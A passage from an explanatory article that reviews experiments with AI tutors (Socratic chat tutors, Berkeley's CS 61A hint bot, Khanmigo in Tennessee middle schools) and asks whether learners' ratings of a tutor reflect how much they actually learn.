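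- The generic-explanation group also saw a labelled diagram and a prepared explanation, identical for everyone.
- The personalised-explanation group saw all of this and, after a mistake, two or three sentences about that particular mistake, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model.
- The Socratic group entered a chat with the same model, which had instructions to withhold the answer and lead them to it with questions. If six replies did not get them there, the tutor gave the equation and explained it.

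In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changes the total, the participant dropped a whole side again and went back to x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

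Participants rated the session right after practising, before they took a five-question test without help, so their scores couldn't influence their ratings. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One had a missing side, like the screening problem, and one combined several complications.

### What the ratings got right and what they missed

The table shows each group's averages. For the judgement of learning, participants rated how much they agreed that the session had prepared them well, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). They rated helpfulness and frustration on the same scale.

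| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Questions like the practice | Missing-side question | Combined question | Judgement of learning | Helpfulness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Generic explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Socratic tutor | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

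On questions similar to the practice questions, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two explanation groups combined. Their judgements of learning were 0.52 SD higher and their helpfulness ratings 0.34 SD higher. They were also 0.39 SD less frustrated and found the session more interesting and less draining, even though it took nearly twice as long. A developer choosing by ratings would have picked the tutor whose learners scored highest.

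The evidence that the Socratic tutor taught more is much weaker than the evidence that people liked it. The difference in scores only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the groups didn't differ reliably on the other two questions. The 9-point advantage is partly due to the low scores of the personalised-explanation group, and it shrinks to 6 points against generic explanations alone. The test also came minutes after practice. Perhaps most importantly, the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. Asher and colleagues predict that the Socratic tutor would still be better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

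Explanations raised ratings without a reliable gain in learning. Compared with the correct-answer group, the other three groups combined rated the feedback 0.45 SD more helpful and gave judgements of learning 0.33 SD higher. They scored 0.19 SD higher on questions like the practice ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.094), and they scored slightly lower on the other two sets of questions.

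This comparison counts the Socratic group among those who received explanations, because its tutor explained each answer at the end. That group gave the highest ratings, so it accounts for much of the difference. Without it, judging by the averages, explanations raised helpfulness ratings by about 0.33 SD over the bare answer, judgements of learning by about 0.15 SD and scores on questions similar to the practice ones by about 0.11 SD. Less than half of the rise in felt learning came from explanations alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a small real gain in learning.

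Participants rated the personalised explanations as slightly more helpful than the generic ones (4.8 against 4.4, p = 0.052) but scored lower with them on all three kinds of question. None of these differences is reliable. Still, a developer relying on ratings would have paid for a model to write personalised explanations with no sign that people learned more from them.

Ratings did predict individual scores to some extent. Across all 400 participants, scores on the questions similar to the practice problems had a correlation of 0.31 with judgements of learning and 0.26 with helpfulness ratings. The number of practice problems people solved at the first attempt was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.58. But the average number was nearly the same in every group, between 0.8 and 1.0 out of 3, so it helps predict who will do well on the test but not which feedback works best.

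### Corrected mistakes and redundant explanations

Only the Socratic group had a chance to correct their mistakes. They made 206 errors in practice, and the tutor led them to the right equation after 131 (64%). Of the 91 people who made at least one error, 89% corrected at least one with the tutor's help.

Asher and colleagues think this explains both the scores and the ratings. When someone overcomes a difficulty and so learns that they can, psychologists call it a mastery experience. In the dog-daycare conversation, writing the correct equation was practice at setting up equations and probably also the most satisfying moment. Students in the Harvard active classes rarely had that moment, because the instructor solved the problem after their own attempts had mostly failed.

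To test this idea, the researchers compared people in the Socratic group who had solved the same number of problems at the first attempt. Each error a person went on to correct was associated with a 0.41 SD higher score on questions similar to the practice problems, 0.43 SD less frustration and a 0.28 SD higher judgement of learning. This fits the explanation but can't establish it, since people whom a tutor can easily lead to an answer would probably do better on a test anyway.

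The results also go against Braga and colleagues' explanation for the ratings at Bocconi, that weaker students dislike demanding teaching most. The reduction in perceived cost was largest for people with the lowest scores on the screening problem, whom Asher and colleagues had worried a series of questions might overwhelm.

The tutor's tone may also help explain its high ratings. Its instructions were to be encouraging and patient, and to congratulate people enthusiastically on a correct answer. In the dog-daycare conversation, it responded to the first wrong equation by praising the participant for using x and y, which the problem had told them to do. The other groups got written feedback with no such conversation. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the tone from those of the questions, the personal feedback and the chance to try again. If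 the praise raised the ratings, it was partly luck that the ratings favored the better tutor. Adding a group that got the same encouragement but no second attempt would help to settle this.

Explanations may have added little because the correct answer already told people what they needed to know. Someone who wrote 2x + 2y = 500 and then sees 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 can work out that they forgot the gate. An explanation is pleasant to read and seems useful, and the reader can't tell that they would have managed without it. Asher and colleagues also suggest that beginners may not be able to take in a full explanation, and that adding personal comments to the generic text may have given people too much to read.

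More specific feedback had a similar result in a different subject. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, taught 197 college students a principle for combining words and pictures in lessons. The students did 13 exercises. Some received comments teachers wrote in advance, while others received an AI system's response to their own answer, along with the most relevant lecture slide and optional audio narration.

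Students gave the AI feedback higher ratings for satisfaction (4.46 against 4.19 out of 5), clarity, specificity and motivation. They also reported less mental effort, 6.2 against 7.2 on a ten-point scale. Scores improved in both groups, and the difference between them on the final test was not significant (p = 0.34). The paper's title calls the learning equivalent, which is too strong, because an experiment of this size would usually miss a difference of 0.2 SD. But students' satisfaction was not a useful guide to how much better the AI feedback taught, if it was better at all.

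### Learners who preferred the more direct tool

Learners don't always like Socratic tutors. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two tutors in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. The Socratic tutor answered requests with open questions throughout. The prompt-refinement tutor checked whether a student's request was clear and showed an intention to learn. If not, it suggested two better versions, and once the request was good enough, it gave an ordinary answer. The analysis covers 66 students, each of whom used one of the tutors in three lab sessions. Each session included 75 minutes of programming tasks, with a test before and after.

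Students rated the prompt-refinement tutor higher for helping them learn (by 0.5 SD) and write useful prompts (by 0.6 SD). They also rated it more effective for solving the task, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It required less work from students, who in the third session copied 17 of the 35 suggested prompts without changing them.

Brender and colleagues conclude that students learned more from the Socratic tutor, although they rated it lower. In the third session, the Socratic group's scores rose by 0.72 SD more between the two tests than the other group's. The first two sessions showed no such difference. In the third, the Socratic group had also started 0.52 SD lower and finished only about 0.2 SD ahead, so some of its larger gain may be a return to normal after a poor first test. The study gives no sign that the tutor students preferred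 taught better, and only weak evidence that it taught worse.

The tutors may also have left students with different habits. In a later three-week project, 52 of the students used an ordinary chatbot with no tutoring instructions. Thirteen of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor mostly asked the chatbot to help them understand something, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Project groups with more students who did this got higher marks in an oral exam than groups with more students who mainly asked for help with faulty code. The researchers found no direct link between the earlier tutor and the exam mark. If the difference in habits is real, ratings given during the labs could hardly have reflected it.

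People can prefer one tool but credit another for what they learned. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025), 41 university teachers and teaching assistants discussed a problem from their own teaching with two chatbots for ten minutes each. The first chatbot asked short, reflective questions. The second gave long answers full of strategies and examples, about 1,800 words per conversation compared with 450 for the first.

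Twenty-one participants preferred the chatbot that gave long answers, while 13 preferred the Socratic one. The researchers also asked participants what they had learned that they would use in their next class, and how they had learned it. Based on the answers, the researchers attributed the learning to the Socratic chatbot for 18 participants and to the long-answer chatbot for 13. Participants' preferences matched the source of their learning in only 39% of cases, compared with the roughly one third expected if the two were unrelated.

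One participant complained about the Socratic chatbot, "I just want it to give me the solution". Participants also rated the long answers as easier to act on, while the two chatbots did about equally well on clarity, tone and encouraging reflection. The researchers didn't test learning, so the result shows only that people's opinions depend on what they are asked to rate. Differences between the underlying models may also explain part of the preference. The Socratic chatbot used a version of Meta's older Llama 2 that the researchers had trained for the purpose, and the other used ChatGPT.

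### Learners who liked the tutor that taught more

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor at Harvard with the kind of active class that students there had rated below a lecture in 2019. The researchers assigned each of 194 physics students to study one topic at home with the tutor and another in class. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and took students through each problem part by part. The researchers gave it step-by-step solutions so that it wouldn't have to work them out itself.

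The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. With students' earlier results and other differences held constant, the AI lesson raised scores by 0.63 standard deviations. Students typically spent 49 minutes on it, compared with 60 minutes in class. The researchers had 174 test scores from the class but only 142 from the AI lesson, which weakens the comparison because the students who skipped the AI lesson at home may have been less motivated.

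Students reported feeling more engaged with the tutor (4.1 against 3.6 out of 5) and more motivated by difficult questions (3.4 against 3.1), but their enjoyment of the two lessons did not differ reliably. Enjoyment is probably closest to what a star rating measures, so a developer who asked only about enjoyment would have missed a large gain in learning.

Younger learners also liked a tutor that gave them feedback on their homework. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) describes a study of 76 pupils learning English at an Italian technical school. For eight weeks, about half did their homework as a conversation with GPT-4, which checked their answers and gave feedback. The others typed answers to the same exercises on their own.

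Pupils with the tutor found the homework 0.59 SD more interesting and were more likely to feel that they had the resources they needed. They also rated the homework 0.36 SD more useful, but that difference was not significant. Their test scores rose 0.25 SD more than the other pupils' scores, which was not significant either. The gain came entirely from the third-year pupils, aged about 16, who improved by 0.60 SD more than their classmates without the tutor. The p-value for this group, 0.044, comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would give about 0.09.

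The fifth-year pupils, aged about 18, gained no more than their classmates. Yet 30 of the 35 pupils who answered said that the tutor had improved their English in practice. Only 19 third-year pupils had used it, so at least 11 of the 30 were in the fifth year. Those fifth-year pupils may have been right, because their homework was written answers on history and literature, while the test was multiple choice.

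### When liking and learning agree

In these studies, learners tended to like the tutor that made them work when their only goal was to learn. Asher's participants had no practical use for a fencing equation, and the Harvard students had a lesson to study. But the robotics students had 75 minutes to finish their programs and Chen's teachers had ten minutes to solve a real problem, so a tool that answered with questions slowed them down. The trial in Turkey doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because practice there counted towards grades and students still found the hint-giving tutor more useful, perhaps because the answer-giving one was so often wrong.

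How long learners stay stuck probably matters too. Asher's tutor gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies, whereas the Socratic tutor at EPFL kept asking questions. Asher and colleagues expect their approach to offer little to people who can already solve the problems, and little to those who can't answer even the smaller questions. The questions would waste the first group's time and lead the second group to fail repeatedly, so ratings would probably fall in both. Developers could then use ratings as a reasonable guide to whether the questions were at the right level for the learner.

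Agreement is also more likely when learners can see what the worse option lacks. The Italian pupils who typed homework alone would have known they were getting no feedback. Learners find it harder to notice that an explanation is unnecessary, or that a clearer one has taught them nothing extra. Ratings may therefore help developers identify a tutor that leaves learners without help, but be of little use for choosing between two that explain things well.

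How developers collect ratings could also change the result. Asher's participants each experienced one kind of feedback and rated the whole session afterwards. If they had chosen between two replies, as in much preference training, many might have picked a complete solution over a question. In Chen's study, the same people took the same problem to both chatbots and preferred the more direct one.

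Learners would also rate single replies before knowing how the conversation ends. In the dog-daycare conversation, the tutor's second question led to another wrong equation, and a participant who rated it at that moment might well have marked it down. The next question led to the right answer, so it might have earned a thumbs-up that the second question had helped make possible.

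## Ratings of an AI tutor's hints in a Berkeley programming course

Asher and colleagues asked learners for their opinion once, at the end of a session. Products usually ask about each reply, and an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, has collected thousands of ratings this way. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared these ratings with what students did to their code after each hint. The results show what such ratings reflect, but not whether better-rated hints taught more, because the study had no scores from tests students took without help.

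### One course and two versions of its tutor

The course, CS 61A, has about 1,000 students a semester. They write short Python programs and check them with an autograder, which runs the code against tests and immediately shows which ones pass. They can resubmit as often as they like without losing marks. Whenever a submission fails a test, an AI tutor running on GPT-4 writes a hint.

In autumn 2024, the tutor based its hints on the problem and the student's code, test results and earlier attempts. In autumn 2025, it also had to identify the student's likely misconceptions from a list written by the instructors and aim the hint at them. Niousha and colleagues call these versions the baseline tutor and the misconception tutor. They chose ten homework problems that appeared in both semesters and analysed 10,235 submissions, 3,188 from 681 students in 2024 and 7,047 from 958 students in 2025.

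### What the five options ask

After a failed submission, students could rate the tutor's hint or skip the question. They rated about 38% of the submissions in the sample, using this scale:

| Score | Option | What the student has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "helpful, all fixed" | Whether the hint helped, and whether the code now works |
| 4 | "helpful, not all fixed" | The same two things |
| 3 | "not helpful but made sense" | Whether she understood a hint that was no use to her |
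| 2 | "not helpful and did not make sense" | The same |
| 1 | "misleading or wrong feedback" | Whether the hint was accurate |

The scale combines usefulness, success, clarity and accuracy. Students can judge success well because the autograder shows whether their code passes. The scale has no option for whether they could write the next program without a hint.

Suppose a student's function should add up the even numbers from 1 to n, but her loop stops just before n. One tutor tells her to change < to <=. All the tests pass, and she chooses the top option. Another tutor asks what number her loop reaches last, and her first attempt to fix the loop fails. If she rates the hint then, the honest answer is 4. Both ratings are accurate, but the hint that needed less thought gets the higher score. Unlike the ratings in the Harvard physics experiment, this scale could favour the wrong teaching even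 if students judged their learning perfectly.

The timing of a rating also matters, because until a student runs her code again, she can only predict whether the hint will work.

*61A Bot Report* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Qi et al., 2024) covers an earlier semester of the same tutor's use, in which students rated 27% of 27,419 hints. They rated 70% of these hints helpful, and in nearly half of those cases said the problem was now solved. They rated another 10% understandable but unhelpful, and 20% incomprehensible, misleading or wrong.

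Students may have called the hints helpful largely because the hints saved them time. Most finished their homework 25% to 50% faster than students at the same rank in earlier years. One student was glad not to be "banging my head against the wall for hours", while another complained that the hints were vague. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues make no claim about learning. They thought exam results were not much worse than before, but did not report a comparison because the exams covered different material each term.

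### What students did after reading a hint

Niousha and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to compare each student's code before and after a hint. The relevance score is the share of the hint's sentences that influenced the student's next edit. The success score is the share of those sentences that the student applied correctly. If a hint has four sentences and the student acts on three but gets only one right, its relevance is 0.75 and its success is 0.33.

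Students acted on more of the misconception tutor's hints than the baseline tutor's in all five assignments, by 9 to 21 percentage points. They also applied the misconception tutor's hints correctly more often in the first two assignments (56% against 26%, and 52% against 33%). The rate of correct application did not differ reliably between the tutors in the third and fifth assignments, and it was slightly higher for the baseline tutor in the fourth.

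GPT-4.1 also labelled each hint on eight features of good teaching. The misconception tutor withheld the answer in 99.7% of its hints, compared with 94.0% for the baseline tutor. It made the next step clear in 88.0% of its hints, slightly less often than the baseline's 89.2%. The researchers see this as a trade-off for more cautious hints, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

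Giving away the answer raised the success score. When the baseline tutor's hints revealed the answer, students correctly applied 68% of the advice they used, compared with 51% when the hints didn't. For the misconception tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%. The researchers suspect that students copied the answers. If so, the success score has the same weakness as practice grades in the Turkish trial.

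### Which hints students called helpful

The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as helpful and the rest as unhelpful. To find out which features of a hint went with helpful ratings, they used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a helpful rating change with one feature while the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of a helpful rating divided by the chance of an unhelpful one, so a hint with a 70% chance of a helpful rating has odds of 2.33.

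In the model with only the two behavioural measures and the semester, the coefficient was 0.420 for relevance and 0.187 for success. The relevance coefficient multiplies the odds of a helpful rating by *e*^0.420, or about 1.52, so the odds are 52% higher when a student acts on every sentence of a hint than when she acts on none. That would raise a 70% chance of a helpful rating to 78%. For success, the odds rise by 21%, which would raise a 70% chance to about 74%. The two tutors differed in relevance by at most 21 points, enough to raise the odds by only about 9%.

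The combined model adds the teaching features. It leaves out tone, because GPT-4.1 found no offensive hints from either tutor.

| Feature of the hint | Coefficient | Odds of a helpful rating multiplied by | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student acted on all of it, compared with none | 0.434 | 1.54 | Yes |
| Student applied all she used correctly, compared with none | 0.176 | 1.19 | Yes |
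| Offers correct, relevant guidance | 0.349 | 1.42 | Yes |
| Recognises that there is a mistake | −0.524 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Shows where the mistake is | 0.260 | 1.30 | No |
| Withholds the answer | −0.206 | 0.81 | No |
| Makes the next step clear | −0.097 | 0.91 | No |
| Fits the student's earlier responses | −0.111 | 0.89 | No |
| Sounds natural | 1.261 | 3.53 | No |

Students were somewhat less likely to call a hint helpful if it withheld the answer, but the estimate is too uncertain to show a real preference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 41% lower odds to 13% higher odds. Very few hints revealed the answer, so there was little to compare against. Counting ratings of 4 and 5 together also hides the difference most likely to appear on this scale, since revealing the answer should mainly move ratings from 4 ("not all fixed") to 5 ("all fixed").

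Hints that recognised a mistake had lower odds of a helpful rating. Niousha and colleagues think students want to know what to do next and get little from hearing only that something is wrong. That is plausible, but the result is fragile. It is only just significant (p = 0.038), mistake recognition was one of seven teaching features tested, and its coefficient was a non-significant −0.155 before the researchers added the behavioural measures.

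The researchers conclude that students' behaviour is more strongly associated with ratings than the quality of the teaching is. The two behavioural measures remain significant in the combined model, but neither they nor the teaching measures predict ratings well. Pseudo R², a measure of fit on which 0 means that the features add nothing, is 0.0048 for the model with only the teaching features, 0.0047 for the behavioural model and 0.0064 for the combined model. All three models therefore miss most of what makes a student call a hint helpful, and the researchers suggest that prior knowledge and the difficulty of the task are among the missing factors.

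The comparison may also understate the importance of the teaching features, because GPT-4.1 labelled them less reliably and labelling errors tend to make a feature look less important. The researchers compared its labels with two people's on 20 interactions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 and 0.44 for the teaching features, 0.67 to 0.76 for relevance, and 0.80 to 1.00 for success.

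The models also have no term for the individual student, although about 900 students gave the 3,869 ratings. Confident programmers who apply hints well and rate them all generously could account for some of the association. Niousha and colleagues use perceived helpfulness to check whether their measures fit students' experience. They say they do not claim that it reflects learning, and they name post-tests as future work.

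### Students who don't rate

The misconception tutor gave fewer answers away, and in the behavioural model its hints had about 25% higher odds of a helpful rating. But different students used the two tutors, a year apart, and they rated about 30% of the sampled submissions in 2024 and 41% in 2025, so the higher odds may not reflect a preference for the misconception tutor.

A change in which hints students rate could produce the whole difference. Suppose both tutors help with 600 of every 1,000 hints. In 2024, students rate 30% of the hints that helped and 30% of those that didn't, which gives 180 helpful ratings and 120 unhelpful ones, or 60% helpful. In 2025, they rate 45% of the hints that helped and 36% of the others, which gives 270 and 144, or 65% helpful. The overall response rates match the real ones, and the odds of a helpful rating rise by 25% without any improvement in the tutor.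 The separate rates for helpful and unhelpful hints are invented, and the actual ones could equally have made a real improvement look smaller. The researchers plan to randomly assign the two tutors to students in the same semester, which would remove the differences between cohorts, but students could still rate one tutor's hints more readily than the other's.

Frequent users also contribute more ratings, because students can rate a hint after each failed attempt. A student who solves a problem at the first attempt has no hint to rate. Students who find the hints useless may stop reading and rating them. The ratings available to researchers can also exclude students who don't consent. The course staff explain in CS 61A's *61A Bot (Extension for VS Code)* that students may use that version of the tutor without letting researchers use their data, and the earlier ratings come only from students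 who agreed.

Researchers can sometimes check how much a missing group matters. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) studied a question-asking tutor in a cybersecurity course at a US public university. Only 309 of the 720 students met the study's conditions, which included agreeing to share their data and completing a survey. In each of the nine modules, the median share of exercises they finished was within 4.8 percentage points of the median for the whole course. This makes it less likely that only the strongest students took part, but doesn't show that the missing students would have had the same opinions.

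Use of that tutor also fell as the course became harder. Between 83% and 90% of participants used it in each of the first six modules and 59% in the last, and students said it was less useful for advanced material. Ratings collected after each reply would therefore have come mostly from the easier modules. Surveys can also be inaccurate, since 16 of the 309 participants said they had never used the tutor, although the logs contained their conversations with it.

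### Asking a different question

Students can give the same feedback different scores depending on what the question asks. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) includes an exit survey of 37 students, who rated generated feedback 3.49 out of 5 for helpfulness but 3.16 for how much they had learned from it. Five gave it a 1 or 2 for helpfulness, and 11 did so for learning. The survey is small, and only 31 of the 37 reported encountering the feedback, so some of the scores can't be based on experience. Still, a developer who asks only about helpfulness would miss students who found the feedback helpful but didn't feel it taught them much.

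The answer options matter too. The smart tutor for circuit analysis in *WIP* (2025) asked students whether its homework feedback was useful. In 91% of the 66 responses from the first week, students said it was, and in another 6% they said they already knew what it told them. A thumbs-up can't distinguish necessary feedback from redundant feedback, which was a problem with the explanations in the fencing experiment.

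An overall score can hide individual failures. In interviews for *That's Not the Feedback I Need!* (2025), students rated an AI programming tutor's helpfulness 8.59 out of 10 on average. The researchers also recorded students thinking aloud and tracked their eyes as they worked, and found 77 times when the feedback had not helped. In 23 of these, the student could not understand the feedback, often because it used a basic term such as "loop" without explaining it. All but one of the 23 involved students with no programming experience. Asking about each hint would have given students a chance to report these cases, though beginners may blame themselves for not understanding.

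Students may judge tutors better when they are asked a narrow question whose answer they can check. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested 13 AI tutors on students preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. Students could press a button to disagree with the tutor's answer to a practice problem. In the quantitative section, tutors whose practice problems experts preferred tended to receive fewer objections (a rank correlation of 0.71). An objection doesn't prove that the tutor made an error, and experts' preferences don't measure learning, but an objection is easier to interpret than a low helpfulness rating.

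### Ratings beside a later test

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, collected optional ratings and also tested learners who received no feedback. They studied 885 college students training to be tutors, who took short online lessons on skills such as praising a pupil or responding to a mistake. In some lessons, students could ask a language model for feedback on a written answer. Every lesson ended with a test worth up to four points.

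Learners rated the feedback 332 times and called it helpful 94% of the time. Those who received it scored 0.10 SD higher on the tests than everyone else, but they had chosen to ask for it. Being offered the feedback had no reliable effect on scores (−0.08 SD, interval −0.17 to 0.01). After adjusting for how likely each learner was to ask, the researchers found significant gains of 0.28 and 0.33 SD in two of the seven lessons.

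Only 20 of the 332 ratings were negative, fewer than three per lesson on average, so the ratings could hardly have identified those two lessons. Thomas and colleagues also report the ratings for all the lessons combined, so readers can't tell from their figures whether the learners who liked the feedback more were the ones who gained from it.

Northcutt and colleagues compared students' learning with their behaviour. Students took a test without help before and after an hour of tutoring. In the quantitative section, students who sent more messages did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice gained more on the test. These associations were not significant in the verbal section, where students sent fewer but longer messages. Their total word count was about the same, so counting messages would have underestimated their engagement.

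## Low student use of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools

Many students who are given an AI tutor hardly use it, and only students who use a tutor can rate it. Low use is the best reason for developers to care whether students like a tutor, because a tutor can't teach students who avoid it. Suppose a tutor raises a student's chance of solving the next equation alone by 10 percentage points whenever she consults it after a mistake, but she consults it after only 17% of her mistakes. It adds an average of 1.7 points per mistake. A tutor that helps by only 4 points adds 2.4 if she consults it after 60% of her mistakes.

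The same arithmetic applies to harmful tutors. If a student copies a tutor's answers and her chance falls by 4 points each time, a more appealing version of that tutor will do her more harm because she will use it more.

The 17% in the example comes from a real trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the median student messaged Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

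### Khanmigo in compulsory remedial lessons

The trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were below grade level in mathematics and had remedial lessons of 25 to 40 minutes a day in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these lessons on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included other mathematics software without an AI tutor.

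The arrangement removed many of the usual obstacles to using educational software. Khanmigo was free to students, the lessons were compulsory and a teacher was in the room. Khanmigo also suggested questions students could send with a click. It coached students with hints and questions instead of giving answers.

Students in the Khanmigo grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of about 30 minutes a week. In the second year, those still in the remedial programme practised for about 45 minutes a week. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers matched the messages of 563 second-year students to their exercise records, which cover about 100,000 sessions. Each session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

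Nearly all the students (96%) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only 33% of practice days and in 14% of exercise sessions. The median was only slightly higher for sessions with a mistake, at 17%, so mistakes did little to make students ask for help. When students did message Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds, partly with a language model. The examples below are the researchers' paraphrases.

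| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers Khanmigo's question without explaining | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | Asks for help checking an answer |
| Contains a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asks what "perpendicular" means |
| Makes little effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Has nothing to do with the exercise | 9.3% | Asks for a joke |

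The 14.5% is probably an underestimate of how much students were thinking. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a bare answer can be a sign of minimal effort, but it is also a natural reply to a tutor that asks questions. The participant in the fencing experiment who finally wrote the correct equation for the dog daycare would probably have been counted in the first row of this table.

### Why students didn't ask

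Oreopoulos and Low reported no student ratings of Khanmigo, so the low use doesn't show that students disliked it. A student who has made a careless mistake doesn't need a tutor, and one who is stuck might ask the teacher instead. Those questions to the teacher wouldn't appear in the message records.

Asking a chatbot for help also takes skill. Khan Academy's leaders have said that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to put their questions into words. Some students may have had no reason to care about a problem once they had lost the mark for it. In one paraphrased exchange, a student demanded the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it.

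Asher and colleagues attribute the low use to the design of tutors like Khanmigo, which, unlike their own, wait for students to ask for help. Students often abandon an assignment after a mistake, so a tutor that waits may never help them.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default shortly after an exercise loaded, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take a more active part during practice, but the new version reached school districts only after the trial had ended.

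Schools can also cause low use. K-12 Dive reports that when Indiana paid for AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24, actual use was lower than the schools had requested, partly because the launch was rushed and some schools completed the training late. A developer who looked only at usage would have wrongly blamed the tutor.

### Effects on mathematics scores

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on the district's mathematics test than students in the other grades. The effect was close to zero in the first year (0.02 SD) and about 0.08 SD in the second. The two-year estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Results from the state's annual test, which the researchers had registered as an equally important outcome, were not yet available.

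Khan Academy emphasises a larger figure from the trial, 0.14 SD, which estimates the effect of staying in the programme for the whole second year. Students left the remedial lessons when their scores improved, so the 0.08 SD estimate includes many who were no longer using the software. The 0.14 SD estimate corrects for that by assuming that students who left kept no benefit. If they kept some, the true effect on participants is smaller than 0.14 SD.

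None of these figures measures the effect of Khanmigo alone, because the students also got Khan Academy's exercises, which the software matched to their test scores. Other research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor has estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The trial's estimate of 0.0072 SD per hour falls within that range, so practice alone could explain the gains, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a contribution from the tutor.

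Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the Khanmigo grades. Those who chatted more with the tutor scored slightly higher, by 0.006 SD for each extra chat per week, but the association disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many skills each student had mastered. They take this as support for the view that practice produced the gains, but the support is weak because if chatting helped students master skills, this adjustment would hide the tutor's contribution.

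### Human tutors who increased use

If low use is what limits AI tutors, getting students to use them more should raise students' scores. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an AI reading tutor in two randomised trials run by a team at Stanford University. The first trial covered 174 pupils in after-school programmes, and the second covered 181 pupils during the school day. Some pupils worked on the platform alone. Others worked in small groups with a human tutor, who encouraged them and solved technical problems but didn't teach reading. The human tutors were programme staff in the first trial and middle school students in the second.

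In the two districts, 39% and 47% of pupils left to use the AI tutor on their own never used it, although they were expected to attend at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below the 30 minutes that the company behind the platform says pupils need to benefit.

Human tutors added about 1 minute of platform use a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. They also increased the number of stories pupils read by 71% and 80%, even though about half of each session went to conversation rather than the platform. Reading scores did not improve, and the estimated effects were slightly negative but not significant.

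This was a weak test of whether more use leads to more learning. The extra time totaled about 22 minutes per pupil in the first trial and 98 minutes in the second. If an hour of reading practice raised scores as much as an hour on Khan Academy, 98 minutes would raise them by about 0.01 SD, too little for a trial with 181 pupils to detect. The large percentage increases in stories read came from a very low base.

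*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) summarises a Stanford research brief as finding that human oversight of AI tutors helps engagement but not achievement. A more accurate summary of these two trials would be that the human tutors didn't raise use enough to reveal an effect on achievement.

### More practice without more learning

A larger experiment in the same Tennessee district did increase practice substantially. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), about 7,000 middle school students spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform the researchers had built. The software randomly assigned each student to have an AI tutor or only worked solutions, and to follow a mastery rule or not. Students under the rule had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while the others could move on much sooner. A week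 later, about 6,300 of the students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule greatly increased every measure of practice on the first exercise:

| First exercise, no AI tutor | Free to move on | Mastery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Minutes spent | 9.0 | 15.7 |
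| Reached three correct in a row | 30% | 58% |

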